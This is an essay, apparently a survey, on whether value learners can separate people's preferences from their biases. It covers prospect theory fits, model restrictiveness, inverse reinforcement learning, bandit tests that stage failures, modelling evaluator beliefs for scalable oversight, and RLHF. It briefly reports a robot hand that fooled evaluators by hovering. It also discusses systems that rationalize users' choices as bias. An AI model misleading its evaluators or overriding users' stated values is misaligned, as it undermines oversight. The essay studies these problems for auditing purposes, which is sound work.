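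These trade-offs are worse in some experiments than in others. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* proposes measuring how much a model's predictions change when each parameter changes, and finds that some values of prospect theory's parameters are easier to recover than others. *Theory as data compression* (2026) reports a similar problem in model recovery, where researchers simulate choices from one theory and check whether that theory explains them better than its rivals do. An unbalanced set of gambles can favor one theory even before researchers collect any data from participants.

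Researchers often have only a few dozen choices per person, so many of them fit everyone at once with a hierarchical model, which assumes that individual parameters come from a group distribution and pulls each person's estimate towards the group. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports significantly more reliable individual estimates from this approach. But when *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation* compared hierarchical and separate fits for people who made risky choices on two occasions, the better method depended on the measure of parameter stability or predictive accuracy.

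Hierarchical fitting also makes it harder to assess a person's objection to their estimate. Suppose a person's own choices imply λ = 1.0, meaning no loss aversion, with a standard error of 0.5, and the group has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined estimate is 1.5. If the person says they aren't loss-averse, their own choices support them, and all the evidence against them comes from other people's choices. Combining the estimates is reasonable when the person resembles the group, but an overseer should be able to see the person's own estimate as well as the combined one.

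### Parameters that follow attention

A parameter can be easy to recover and still not describe a fixed trait. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018) reports that people who attended relatively more to losses than to gains had different fitted values of λ, the loss-aversion parameter. In a second experiment, the researchers manipulated this attention, and λ changed systematically. So a display that draws attention to losses can change the loss aversion that a value learner infers from its users' choices. These results don't show which display reveals what users want, because drawing attention to losses could either distort their judgment or correct an earlier failure to notice the losses.

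*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) includes attention in its model of the human. Its simulated driver considers only some of the objects on the road when planning. The driver weighs how well the resulting plan would work against a small penalty for each object noticed, but may also have a bias towards noticing or ignoring a type of object. The system has to infer these biases from the driving.

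The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers in a grid world, with random biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The system recovered the first two biases well and the third less accurately. Hitting a parked car cost 100 points and ended the drive, so noticing parked cars was usually valuable enough to outweigh the driver's bias. The drivers' behavior therefore gave the least evidence about the bias that could have the worst consequences, and an auditor shouldn't assume such a bias is harmless because the estimate of it is vague.

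Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain a driver who overlooked ice with a model that assumed full attention. Even after they added a reward for driving on ice and fitted the model's noise and discount rate, it drove more erratically than the driver and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. The rigid model's error was visible in its predictions in this case, but such errors are not always visible there.

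The study then used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real-world driving. From 80 simulated drives per artificial driver, equivalent to 12 minutes on the road, the system reliably recovered three attention biases, but it was given the drivers' rewards in advance. Inferring biases and values together from human drivers is harder and remains an open problem.

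### How much a theory rules out

A model may fit people's choices well because it has captured something about them, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026) separate these possibilities by fitting the model to random data as well as real data. In their main example, the real data are the average certainty equivalents that 179 people gave for 25 two-prize lotteries. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a person considers as good as the lottery.

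For the random data, the researchers invent an answer for every lottery. The answers must obey only two rules: each lies between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery that is better in every respect gets a higher answer. They repeat this 1,000 times, fit the theory to each invented data set, and calculate

restrictiveness = (theory's average error) / (baseline's average error)

The baseline values each lottery at its average payoff. A restrictiveness of 0 means the theory can fit any permitted data set, and 1 means it fits random data no better than the baseline. A second measure, completeness, is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the theory achieves on the real answers.

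A three-parameter version of prospect theory was 95% complete, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28. Given enough data, it would have predicted fairly well almost any set of answers that followed the two rules. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory with two parameters, had a higher restrictiveness of 0.47, but it was only 27% complete because the answers it ruled out included much of what people actually did.

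Counting parameters would not have predicted these results. Among the simpler versions of the two theories, restrictiveness reached as high as 0.92 and differed widely between versions with the same number of parameters. The parameter for the curvature of the probability weighting function improved the fit a great deal while reducing restrictiveness only slightly. The parameter that raises or lowers the whole function improved the fit only a little and made the model much less restrictive. One version with two parameters was both more flexible and less accurate than another with only one.

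A model's restrictiveness depends on the questions people are asked as well as on its formula. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rose to 0.57 on lotteries with three prizes and to 0.83 on lotteries with six. An auditor who suspects that a human model can explain anything can therefore test it on more complex choices before asking for parameters to be removed. The measure also depends on how researchers define the range of questions. Fudenberg, Gao and You find in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* that theories look more restrictive over a continuous range of cases than over a finite set.

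Rigid models sometimes do very well. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also studied people's first moves in 466 simple games. In a one-parameter model, players expect opponents to move at random and respond by the softmax rule. This model had a restrictiveness of 0.970 and a completeness of 72.7%. Adding a second parameter, for how many steps ahead players reason about each other, raised completeness to only 72.9%. A model with the reasoning steps but without the softmax noise reached 43.6%, so in this setting the noise parameter added far more to completeness than the reasoning parameter did.

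An audit needs a model to be both restrictive and identifiable, and a model can have one property without the other. When a person chose between A and B in two orders, we used the two log-odds to calculate a value difference and a first-position bias. The answer was unique, given the assumptions, but the model had zero restrictiveness because it could have fitted any two log-odds. Adding a third option, C, and asking about every pair in both orders gives six log-odds for three unknowns, so the data could then contradict the model. The softmax rule is restrictive but not identifiable. It requires the log-odds of A over C to equal those of A over B plus those of B over C, which people's choices may violate, but no choices can separate the rationality parameter from the scale of the rewards.

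Putting a prior on a flexible formula's parameters can make it rigid. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends the restrictiveness measure to theories that come with such a prior. Basing the prior on parameter values from earlier studies raised prospect theory's restrictiveness by 0.816, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. An overseer who sees only the formula would therefore badly misjudge how flexible the system is. Whether this calibration improves the model depends on how closely the earlier volunteers resemble the person whose values are being learned.

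### Rewards, beliefs and discounting

Economists also use dynamic discrete choice models to study choices that affect later ones, such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these models and the main methods of inverse reinforcement learning lead to the same softmax formula.

Economists and machine learning researchers can interpret that formula differently. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them, and their behavior looks random because they know things the analyst doesn't. An early Bayesian method in machine learning instead treats the randomness as error. Suppose someone picks A 80% of the time and B the rest. If the B choices are errors, an assistant that always provides A corrects them. If the person had good reasons for choosing B, the same assistant is wrong 20% of the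 time. The choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations, so a better fit can't show which one is right.

A dynamic choice depends on the rewards, the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. Observed choices alone aren't enough to identify all three. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers in a problem with ten situations and two actions, while a complete description of the behavior supplies only ten. Economists therefore add assumptions. Many assume that people's beliefs are correct and fix the discount rate. Others assume the reward and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis players, for instance, researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and estimated the servers' beliefs about their chances with each direction of serve.

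Even with known beliefs and a known discount rate, several reward functions usually fit the same choices. In an invented example, someone decides every morning whether to go to the gym. They are fit the next day if they go and unfit if they skip. They discount each day by a factor of 0.9 and follow the softmax rule with a rationality parameter of 1. They might enjoy the gym, valuing it at 1 more than staying home, and not care about being fit. Or they might dislike the gym, valuing it at 8 less than staying home, but value a day of being fit at 10. In the second case, going is also worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 more than staying home, so they would go equally often in both cases.

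| Situation | Goes to the gym if they enjoy it | Goes to the gym if they only want to be fit |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 73% | 73% |
| A payment worth 0.5 for each visit | 82% | 82% |
| A pill that makes them fit either way | 73% | 0.03% |

The prediction about the payment is the same under both explanations and, given the other assumptions, under every other reward that fits the observed behavior. This is because the difference between any two such rewards cancels out as long as actions keep leading to the same places. The pill changes where the actions lead, so the predictions about it differ.

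Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that some predictions about new situations are identifiable even when the reward isn't. An overseer can therefore ask whether every reward that fits would lead the system to the same action, which is a more modest and more useful question than whether these are the person's true values. The answer still depends on what counts as admissible. If the payment arrives a month later, for example, the prediction also depends on the assumed discount rate.

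A common way to select a single reward is to assume that one action, such as doing nothing, has a known value in every situation. In the gym case, assuming that a day at home is always worth 0 selects the first explanation and rules out the person who values fitness, for whom a day at home is worth 10 when they are fit. Rawat and Rust call such an assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong one still fits the observed behavior perfectly.

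Observing people with the same reward in different environments can help identify that reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact condition under which demonstrations from two experts determine the reward up to a constant. They also prove that no number of experts is enough when part of the environment, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else. For example, a farmer's choices on the farm can't reveal how much the farmer enjoys sunshine, because none of those choices brings more of it. This gap doesn't affect advice about planting, but it could lead to bad advice about moving to a sunnier region.

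### Auditing a claim about mammograms

One dispute shows how hard it can be to check whether data identify a bias. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2015), the economists Hanming Fang and Yang Wang studied why many women don't get mammograms. Their human model allowed for present bias, an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate, and for naivety, the failure to foresee one's own present bias. They estimated that both contributed to women skipping mammograms. If that is right, some of these women would welcome a push to go, but if they instead find the scan unpleasant or expect little benefit from it, pushing them would be an imposition.

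To separate present bias from dislike of the scan, the method relies on facts that change what a woman expects from the future but not how she feels about the scan today. One such fact might be how long her parents lived. Fang and Wang offered a proof that these facts make the model "generically" identifiable, which readers would normally take to mean identifiable except in rare special cases.

In a comment on that proof, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020) objected that Fang and Wang's definition of "generic" lets a model count as generically identifiable even if it is identifiable nowhere, and they gave a simple example of such a model. They concluded that the proposition had no implications for identification, and added that its proof was incorrect and incomplete.

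A toy model illustrates the objection. Suppose we ask a person the same question twice, and the model predicts that the log-odds both times equal a value plus a bias, so it can only produce pairs of equal numbers. Almost all pairs are unequal, and no setting of the value and bias fits those. It is therefore true that for almost all conceivable data, at most one setting fits, even though infinitely many settings fit every pair the model can produce.

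The comment removed a general argument that the data could reveal present bias in mammography decisions, an argument other researchers had cited for several years. It did not show that present bias plays no part in those decisions. Checking the estimates or their predictive accuracy would not have exposed the problem, and finding it took specialists reading a proof. However, the specialists had a claim to check because the flexible model included the bias explicitly.

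Specialists can also show that choice data do identify some parameters. According to Rawat and Rust, other work by Abbring and Daljord showed this for the ordinary discount factor, provided that people's beliefs are correct and the rewards meet certain restrictions.

### Whether people see the same biases

When there is no proof or answer key, researchers sometimes compare a model's judgments with those of ordinary people. Evans and colleagues did this with the simulated diner who passes a donut store on the way to a vegetarian cafe.

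In their first experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations for a new trip. The explanations came from what participants had written in a pilot study, rather than from the researchers. People rated temptation highest when the diner ended up at the donut store, and avoiding temptation highest when the diner took a long way round to the cafe. This suggests that people do explain behavior by the kind of bias in the model, at least when they have evidence of a contrary preference.

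The second experiment removed the background information and asked 71 people to write explanations. They now mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, such as the diner not knowing about a nearer donut store or liking the farther one better. The model's three leading explanations for each trip matched people's, and it also ranked temptation below the others. Temptation explains the trip only if the diner prefers the cafe to the donuts by a moderate amount. If the gap is too small, the diner wouldn't set out for the cafe, and if it is too large, they wouldn't give in. Bayesian inference gives less weight to an explanation that works only for a narrow range of values. This keeps a flexible model from automatically attributing a choice to a bias if the model considers its whole range of settings, but not if it keeps only the best-fitting one.

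The third experiment showed 50 people the diner's two visits to a donut store and one to the cafe. Of these people, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the model's probability of 59%. This agreement gives the model only limited support, because the margin of error was 7 percentage points and the result is compatible with an even split. The result does count against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often. The two percentages also measure different things, since 59% is the probability the model assigned to the preference and 54% is the share of people who inferred it, who could have disagreed with the others while each person was confident.

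More fundamentally, the diner was a drawing on a map, so it had no true preference. The model could reflect a prejudice about donuts that people also hold, and their agreement would then hide it. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgment as the standard for such systems.

### Who may call a choice a mistake

Economists who want to judge policies by people's preferences face the same problem when those preferences seem to change with how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule that separates the options from the conditions in which someone chooses, such as the order of a list. Roughly, A is better than B for a person if they never choose B when A is available, whatever the conditions. If someone picks A whether it is listed first or second, the rule ranks A above B, but if they always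 pick the top item, it gives no ranking.

To get a ranking in such cases, an analyst may discard some choices as mistakes, but Bernheim and Rangel require evidence from outside the choices that the person misunderstood the situation, for example through a failure of attention or memory. One of their examples is an American visitor to London who looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. We can tell that this is an error without a theory of the visitor's hidden preferences, because the visitor didn't know a car was coming.

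This standard would block the worst kind of rationalizing, in which a value learner attributes a choice to bias only because the choice conflicts with its own estimate of the person's values. It would require outside evidence, such as a recording showing that the person never looked at the second option. Present bias is harder to judge. By this standard, a woman who missed an appointment because she forgot it made a mistake, but one who remembered it and skipped it because she cared more about the present may not have.

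Robert Sugden doubts that removing mistakes will leave a consistent set of preferences. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argue that much of behavioral economics pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. They imagine a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, the customer might still want whichever is at the front, without making any mistake.

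If Sugden is right, the value difference of 0.896 for the person with the first-position bias may not describe anything in that person. We calculated it by assuming that a preference independent of order exists and that order adds to it. This objection is strongest against systems that estimate a bias and subtract it. It has less force against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which does not depend on an inner agent and leaves some options unranked. It also does not apply to errors of fact. The man who buys anchovies because he misread the can has made a mistake whether or not his preferences about fish are consistent.

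In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities to get what they want and are willing to pay for, instead of reconstructing what they would want if they reasoned perfectly. A value learner could follow this advice by offering both options and letting the person choose, though it would still have to put one of them first.

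## Extra evidence that separates values from biases

A flexible human model becomes testable when someone collects evidence for which its competing explanations make different predictions. Reversing the order of the options provided this evidence for the person who picks A 80% of the time when it is at the top of the list and 60% of the time when it is at the bottom. It separated a value difference of 0.896 from a first-position bias of 0.490.

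That answer holds only while the human model has no other bias to consider. Suppose A is a famous brand of coffee, B is an unknown one, and the designers add a parameter for the pull of a famous name. The name goes wherever A goes, so the two equations become

value difference + brand bias + first-position bias = 1.386

value difference + brand bias − first-position bias = 0.405

The first-position bias is still 0.490, but the data now determine only that the value difference and the brand bias add up to 0.896. The person may like the taste of A, or they may prefer the taste of B but be swayed by A's name. Reversing the order again won't separate the two, because the brand bias has the same sign in both equations.

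Hiding the brand names would help separate their effect from the rest of the value difference. Suppose the person then picks A 65% of the time at the top and 41% at the bottom. The log-odds are 0.619 and −0.364, which average to a value difference of 0.13, so the brand name accounts for the other 0.77. These choices also test the model, because they could have implied a different first-position bias but gave 0.49 again. As with position, the 0.77 may still belong in the reward, since some people buy a brand because they trust how it treats its farmers.

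Each new bias parameter needs a test of this kind, which changes the effect of that bias and leaves everything else alone. Some tests are hard to devise. For example, a test can't remove a dessert's sweetness and still offer the same dessert. Extra parameters also require more data. With 100 choices in each order, the original value difference of 0.896 has a standard error of 0.16, so the person clearly favors A. After adding 100 choices in each order without the names, the value difference is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.15, so the person may have no preference. An overseer can check which test determines each bias parameter, because a parameter without a test gets its value from the prior.

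### A biased user and an unbiased user who act alike

A bias can also distort how people perceive the results of their own choices. Biechy and colleagues study this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, such as slot machines or places to have lunch.

The simulated user starts with a range of beliefs about each option's success rate. At every step they draw one plausible rate per option at random from those beliefs, take the option with the highest draw, and use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs from the result. This method, called Thompson sampling, leads them to try uncertain options at first and settle on good ones later. A biased user reasons the same way but misperceives some of the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

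With a fixed bias, the user registers a success as a success with probability h and mistakes a failure for a success with probability f, whatever they expected. An option with a true success rate μ then seems to succeed at the rate

perceived rate = h · μ + f · (1 − μ)

For example, with h = 0.75 and f = 0.15, true rates of 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% look like 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user chooses exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. The proof goes one step at a time. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of taking each option. Whichever they take, they have the same chance of perceiving a success, so their updated beliefs follow the same distribution, and so does their next choice. An observer who starts out thinking that a bias is 50% likely will therefore still think so, however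 many lunches they observe.

In simulations, trained classifiers and an estimate of the best possible decision rule were correct about 50% of the time, no better than chance. One test setting had h = 0.3 and f = 0.8, so that better options looked worse to the user. Such a user tends to settle on the option that is worst for them, and an assistant that relied on their choices would keep offering it.

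The theorem assumes the observer has no information about the real results. In the simulations, an observer who saw the payoffs could tell the two users apart. Independent records of outcomes, such as how often a restaurant makes its customers ill, may therefore be an easier remedy than an experiment. Biechy and colleagues also suggest that watching many users in the same environment could reveal its true success rates, but only if the observer can narrow down which environments are possible.

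### Forced failures

Confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' version, the user notices every success but often takes a failure for a success, and does so more often the more they expected one:

probability of noticing a failure ≤ C · (1 − m)^p

Here m is the success rate that the user expects, p is a number above 1, and a smaller C means a stronger bias. Such a user can get stuck with a bad option forever. In one simulation, the best of four options succeeded 80% of the time, but 1,824 of 4,000 users got stuck on an option that succeeded 50% of the time. Their estimate of its success rate climbed towards 100%. After 1,000 rounds, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

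The same stubbornness makes this bias detectable. The observer makes the favored option fail several times in a row and watches what the user does next. Suppose the user's initial beliefs about that option are equivalent to five successes and one failure, so the user expects it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects 5/22, or 23%. The alternatives look better at 33% and 38%, so this user usually switches. A user who took every failure for a success expects 21/22, or 95%, and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures is enough to identify the bias with a chosen error rate if the user is confident enough at the start. In this case, their formula guarantees an error rate of at most 10% after 260 failures, but in simulations about 16 failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly.

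In a gentler version, the user always chooses freely, and the only intervention is that the option is made to fail when they pick it. This version took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1, because they soon stopped picking that option.

These results assume a very strong bias. With the simulation's values of C = 0.01 and p = 2, a user who expects success 83% of the time notices about one failure in 3,600. At C = 3, the user notices about 8% of failures, and the two versions needed 18 and 34 rounds. At C = 4, the user notices 11%, and the more intrusive version needed 24 rounds, while the gentler one had not reached the target after 600. Mild confirmation bias, which is probably more common, therefore requires the more intrusive test.

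Forced failures may also reveal nothing about a fixed bias. If the user never mistakes a failure for a success (f = 0), a forced failure looks the same to the biased user and to their unbiased double, so no schedule of forced failures can separate them. An example is someone who overlooks some good meals but never a bad one. When f is above 0, forced failures do separate the two. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would do this well, and whether confirmation bias can be detected just by watching.

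Persistence is also ambiguous evidence of bias. A customer who returns after 16 bad lunches fits the confirmation-bias model well, but they may go back because their brother is the cook. The bandit model can't represent that reason because it assumes that the user wants successes as the observer counts them. Biechy and colleagues mention habits, risk preferences and changing goals among the other explanations that their guarantees don't cover. The test can distinguish accurate from inaccurate perception once we have decided what counts as success, but that is part of what a value learner was supposed to learn.

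### The cost of testing people

Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive for real users, who would get frustrated, lose trust or leave. Most of the disruption would fall on people without the bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have it, and the test is wrong about 5% of each group. The test finds 95 of the 100 biased users and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so almost a third of the people it flags are unbiased. Those 900 also experience more than 14,000 forced failures in total. Knowing that someone has a bias also does not by itself improve their decisions.

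Forcing a failure also means deceiving the user about how good an option is. Biechy and colleagues write that "fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited" and would limit such tests to consenting people, low stakes and counter-evidence that users can verify. I think these conditions are right, but someone who has agreed to a test may suspect that the failures are staged, and would then have good reason to stay with the option. Real counter-evidence, such as a hygiene report, avoids the deception, but the observer can't arrange for it to arrive 16 times in a row.

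In return, the overseer gets a log of every intervention and the user's response to it, and can reapply the decision rule by hand. How useful the log is depends on who reads it. When the small language model Qwen3-4B acted as the observer, its confidence scores ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92% of the time, but its yes-or-no verdicts leveled off at 68% correct. The model showed a similar bias when it played the user. After reading that an option had usually worked, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes.

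### When a broader model still recovers the values

Adding a parameter to a human model doesn't always make an audit harder, even when no one has found a test for that parameter. Lang and Forré (2025) prove this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, and their theorem is the strongest formal argument that a flexible human model need not harm inference.

Evaluators can misjudge what an AI system has done. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators who watched the video sometimes approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A system with information about the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

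Lang and Forré describe behavior by its features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. Each behavior has actual features and the features that the evaluator believes it has, and each feature has a weight that represents how much the evaluator likes it:

evaluator's score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its weight)

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)

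The system has the scores and, by assumption, both sets of strengths, and must find the weights. The *ambiguity* is the set of all changes to the true values that would leave every score unchanged. If there are none, the model is *complete*, and the scores determine the values. A model is certain to be complete if the actual features of every possible behavior are a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed they saw. So the evaluator needs to notice a fault only some of the time.

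In Lang and Forré's example, a person reviews code (the scores here are invented). Program X works but has a security flaw that the reviewer misses, and they give it a 2. From this score alone, the system can't determine the weight of a security flaw, and it might even learn a positive one. The reviewer then sees program Y, which also works and has the same flaw, but this time they spot it and give the program −3. Working code must therefore have a weight of 2 and a security flaw a weight of −5, so program X is also worth −3 to this reviewer, although they gave it a 2.

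The system is not rationalizing when it overrules the reviewer's own score, because the evidence from Y favors that reading. An overseer can also check the reading by seeing whether the reviewer's score drops from 2 to −3 when someone points out the flaw in X.

A rigid model that assumes the reviewer sees everything does worse. If other programs have already shown that working code has a weight of 2, fitting the rigid model to X alone gives the security flaw a weight of 0, as if the reviewer didn't mind it at all. Adding Y means fitting scores of 2 and −3 for two programs with the same features. The least-squares fit then gives the flaw a weight of −2.5, half the right size.

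An assumption can also replace missing evidence. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child, Alice, scores three stories, and her scores are enough to work out how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling and moral lessons (weights of −2, 2 and −1). None of the stories is scary, so her taste for scariness can't be worked out from her scores. If the designers assume that a child's taste for scariness is the exact opposite of their taste for moral lessons, scariness gets a weight of 1. An overseer can test the assumption by giving Alice a scary story with a moral, which she should score at 0 if the assumption is right.

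In practice nobody knows exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask what happens when the system uses a broader model. A model *covers* the true one if it can reproduce both the scores and the true values for any weights the evaluator might have. A covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one, so flexibility can do harm. But if the covering model is complete, any weights that fit the scores give the right values. This is because some weights in a covering model give both the right scores and the right values, and completeness means that any other weights with the same scores give the same values.

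In the example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and earns a reward of 1 only if it presses a button while over it. The evaluator's view shows left and right but not up and down, and the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation. Two broader models treat a situation and its mirror image as different, and both assume that only pressing can earn a reward. One also requires mirror images to have equal rewards, and it recovers the evaluator's values exactly. Without this requirement, the other model can't rule out a reward of 1 for pressing in one position where the hand misses the button and −1 for pressing in the upside-down version. The evaluator can't tell these positions apart and considers them equally likely, so the two rewards cancel out in every score.

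Both models cover the evaluator, but the extra freedom did harm in only one of them. The remaining ambiguity is therefore more useful for an overseer to check than the number of parameters. It doesn't depend on what the evaluator values, so an overseer can calculate it before anyone has given a score.

Whether the model covers the evaluator is a factual question about a person, and no such calculation can answer it. This is also why the theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof. Lang and Forré need someone to specify in advance what the evaluator believes about each behavior. They point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", could represent any evaluator, but we would have to know the values already to specify how much goodness each behavior contains.

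As a practical method, they suggest using the internal activity of a large neural network as the features. The same network, instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, would supply the beliefs. They call this step speculative, and they ran no experiments. The result would also be hard to interpret, because the features would be many unnamed numbers.

### Choosing the questions and the settings

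A system can look for informative evidence itself, usually by asking the question whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the value difference and the first-position bias have the same normal prior, with a standard deviation of 1, for the person who picks A 80% of the time when A is at the top. The system can already predict how often the person picks A in that order, so it would learn nothing from more of those choices. For the reversed order, it predicts log-odds of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so reversing the order is very informative. The system could find this test without human help, but it would never propose hiding the brand name unless its human model already had a parameter for brands.

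Merker and colleagues use such a rule in the robot that tells people which features it is unsure about. In their user study of twelve people, the explanations made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose and reduced the workload. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their ranking of the methods showed no significant preference for explanations. One participant liked weighing up all the features without being told where to look.

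That participant had a point. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first and then reduced performance, because the answers to such narrow questions didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. A wrong diagnosis also did harm. When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it threw away good information and performed worse until the new answers made up for the loss. The robot in the user study always had the correct diagnosis, so the study doesn't show whether people would catch a wrong one. They would at least have a chance to, because the person who taught the robot can dispute a statement like "I'm unsure how far to stay from people."

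Choosing the environment can reveal more than choosing the question. In the gym example, paying the person for each visit couldn't show whether they enjoyed the gym or wanted to be fit, but giving them a pill that made them fit whether or not they went could. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding such environments. As a warm-up, the system collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward it knows least about. After the warm-up, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are.

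In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version without the warm-up often chose unsolvable mazes. In such a maze, an expert who can't reach any of the goals wanders about evenly, which shows that the squares they can reach are all worth the same to them. Choosing among environments made no difference when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

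The conclusion about the squares depends on the human model. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert follows the softmax rule with a known rationality parameter, and they extend their guarantees to other experts by adding an error that grows with how far the expert falls short. Someone who wandered because they were lost or had given up would lead the system to the same conclusion. More demonstrations also can't remove the error in parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal. An overseer can ask for a list of those parts to see where the learned reward is a guess.

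### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead keep a simple human model and try to change how people answer, so that their answers fit the model. They do this without aiming to change what people value.

Their volunteers compared short clips of a delivery game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. The usual human model in RLHF assumes that people prefer the clip with more points. Another model assumes that they prefer the clip with less *regret*, which is how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones available. If the vehicle in one clip collects a coin while driving away from the destination, and the vehicle in the other drives towards the destination without collecting anything, the points model predicts that people will prefer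 the first clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's preferences follow one model or the other by displaying each clip's points or regret, teaching people to calculate it, or rewording the question. For example, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to think about points. The table compares each group with a control group.

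| Intervention | Target model | People | Answers closer to the target model? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Points | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Points | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
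| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Points | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The groups are small, and the last column is based on a reading of performance curves, not a statistical test. Still, fit and the quality of the learned reward did not always improve together. People who had learned to count points matched the points model much better, but the reward learned from them was worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the points model's problems with identifiability. People who had learned to calculate regret in one game didn't match the regret model any better in a new one, perhaps because they were tired, but the learned reward improved. An overseer should therefore not take a closer fit as evidence of more accurate values.

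Rewording a question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question was meant to make people consider where a path ends up as well as the points along it. The question shifted their answers significantly towards the regret model, which was not the target.

This approach gives the overseer an easily read human model and a control group, but it may remove the evidence that the model is wrong. If people learn to answer by counting points, their answers can no longer show that they care about something else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could measure the damage or benefit because they had chosen the rewards themselves. With people's own values, nobody could tell from the answers whether the training had made them easier to interpret or had overwritten a real objection.

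### Tasks with known goals

The methods give an overseer different things to check, and each check leaves a different question open.

| Method | What an overseer can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order or hide a name | Whether one estimate of the bias fits all the conditions | Whether the effect is a mistake or a taste |
| Force failures | The user's next choice, against a log of the failures | Whether the user had a good reason to persist |
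| Model the evaluator's beliefs | The remaining ambiguity, and the evaluator's new score after learning what they missed | Whether the model covers the evaluator |
| Choose informative environments | Which parts of the reward no environment revealed | Whether the person was as rational as the system assumes |
| Train people to fit the model | The difference from people without the training | Whether the training hid an objection |

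Most of the open questions concern the human model. An overseer can check it more directly with tasks in which the person's goal is known, because any departure from that goal is by definition an error. The delivery game was such a task, and it provided evidence about the standard assumption in RLHF. In the new game, untrained people matched the regret model better than people who had learned to count points matched the points model.

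An overseer could mix tasks like this into ordinary data collection. The simplest test for first-position bias is to offer two identical options. The value difference is then 0, so a bias of 0.490 predicts that the person will choose the top one 62% of the time. Questions with verifiable answers could measure biases that affect harder judgments. The overseer could then compare the bias measured in these tasks with the bias the system infers where nobody knows the person's values. If the system can explain why someone keeps choosing A only with a first-position bias of 2.386, but the same person shows a bias of 0.490 between identical options, the system is probably rationalizing.

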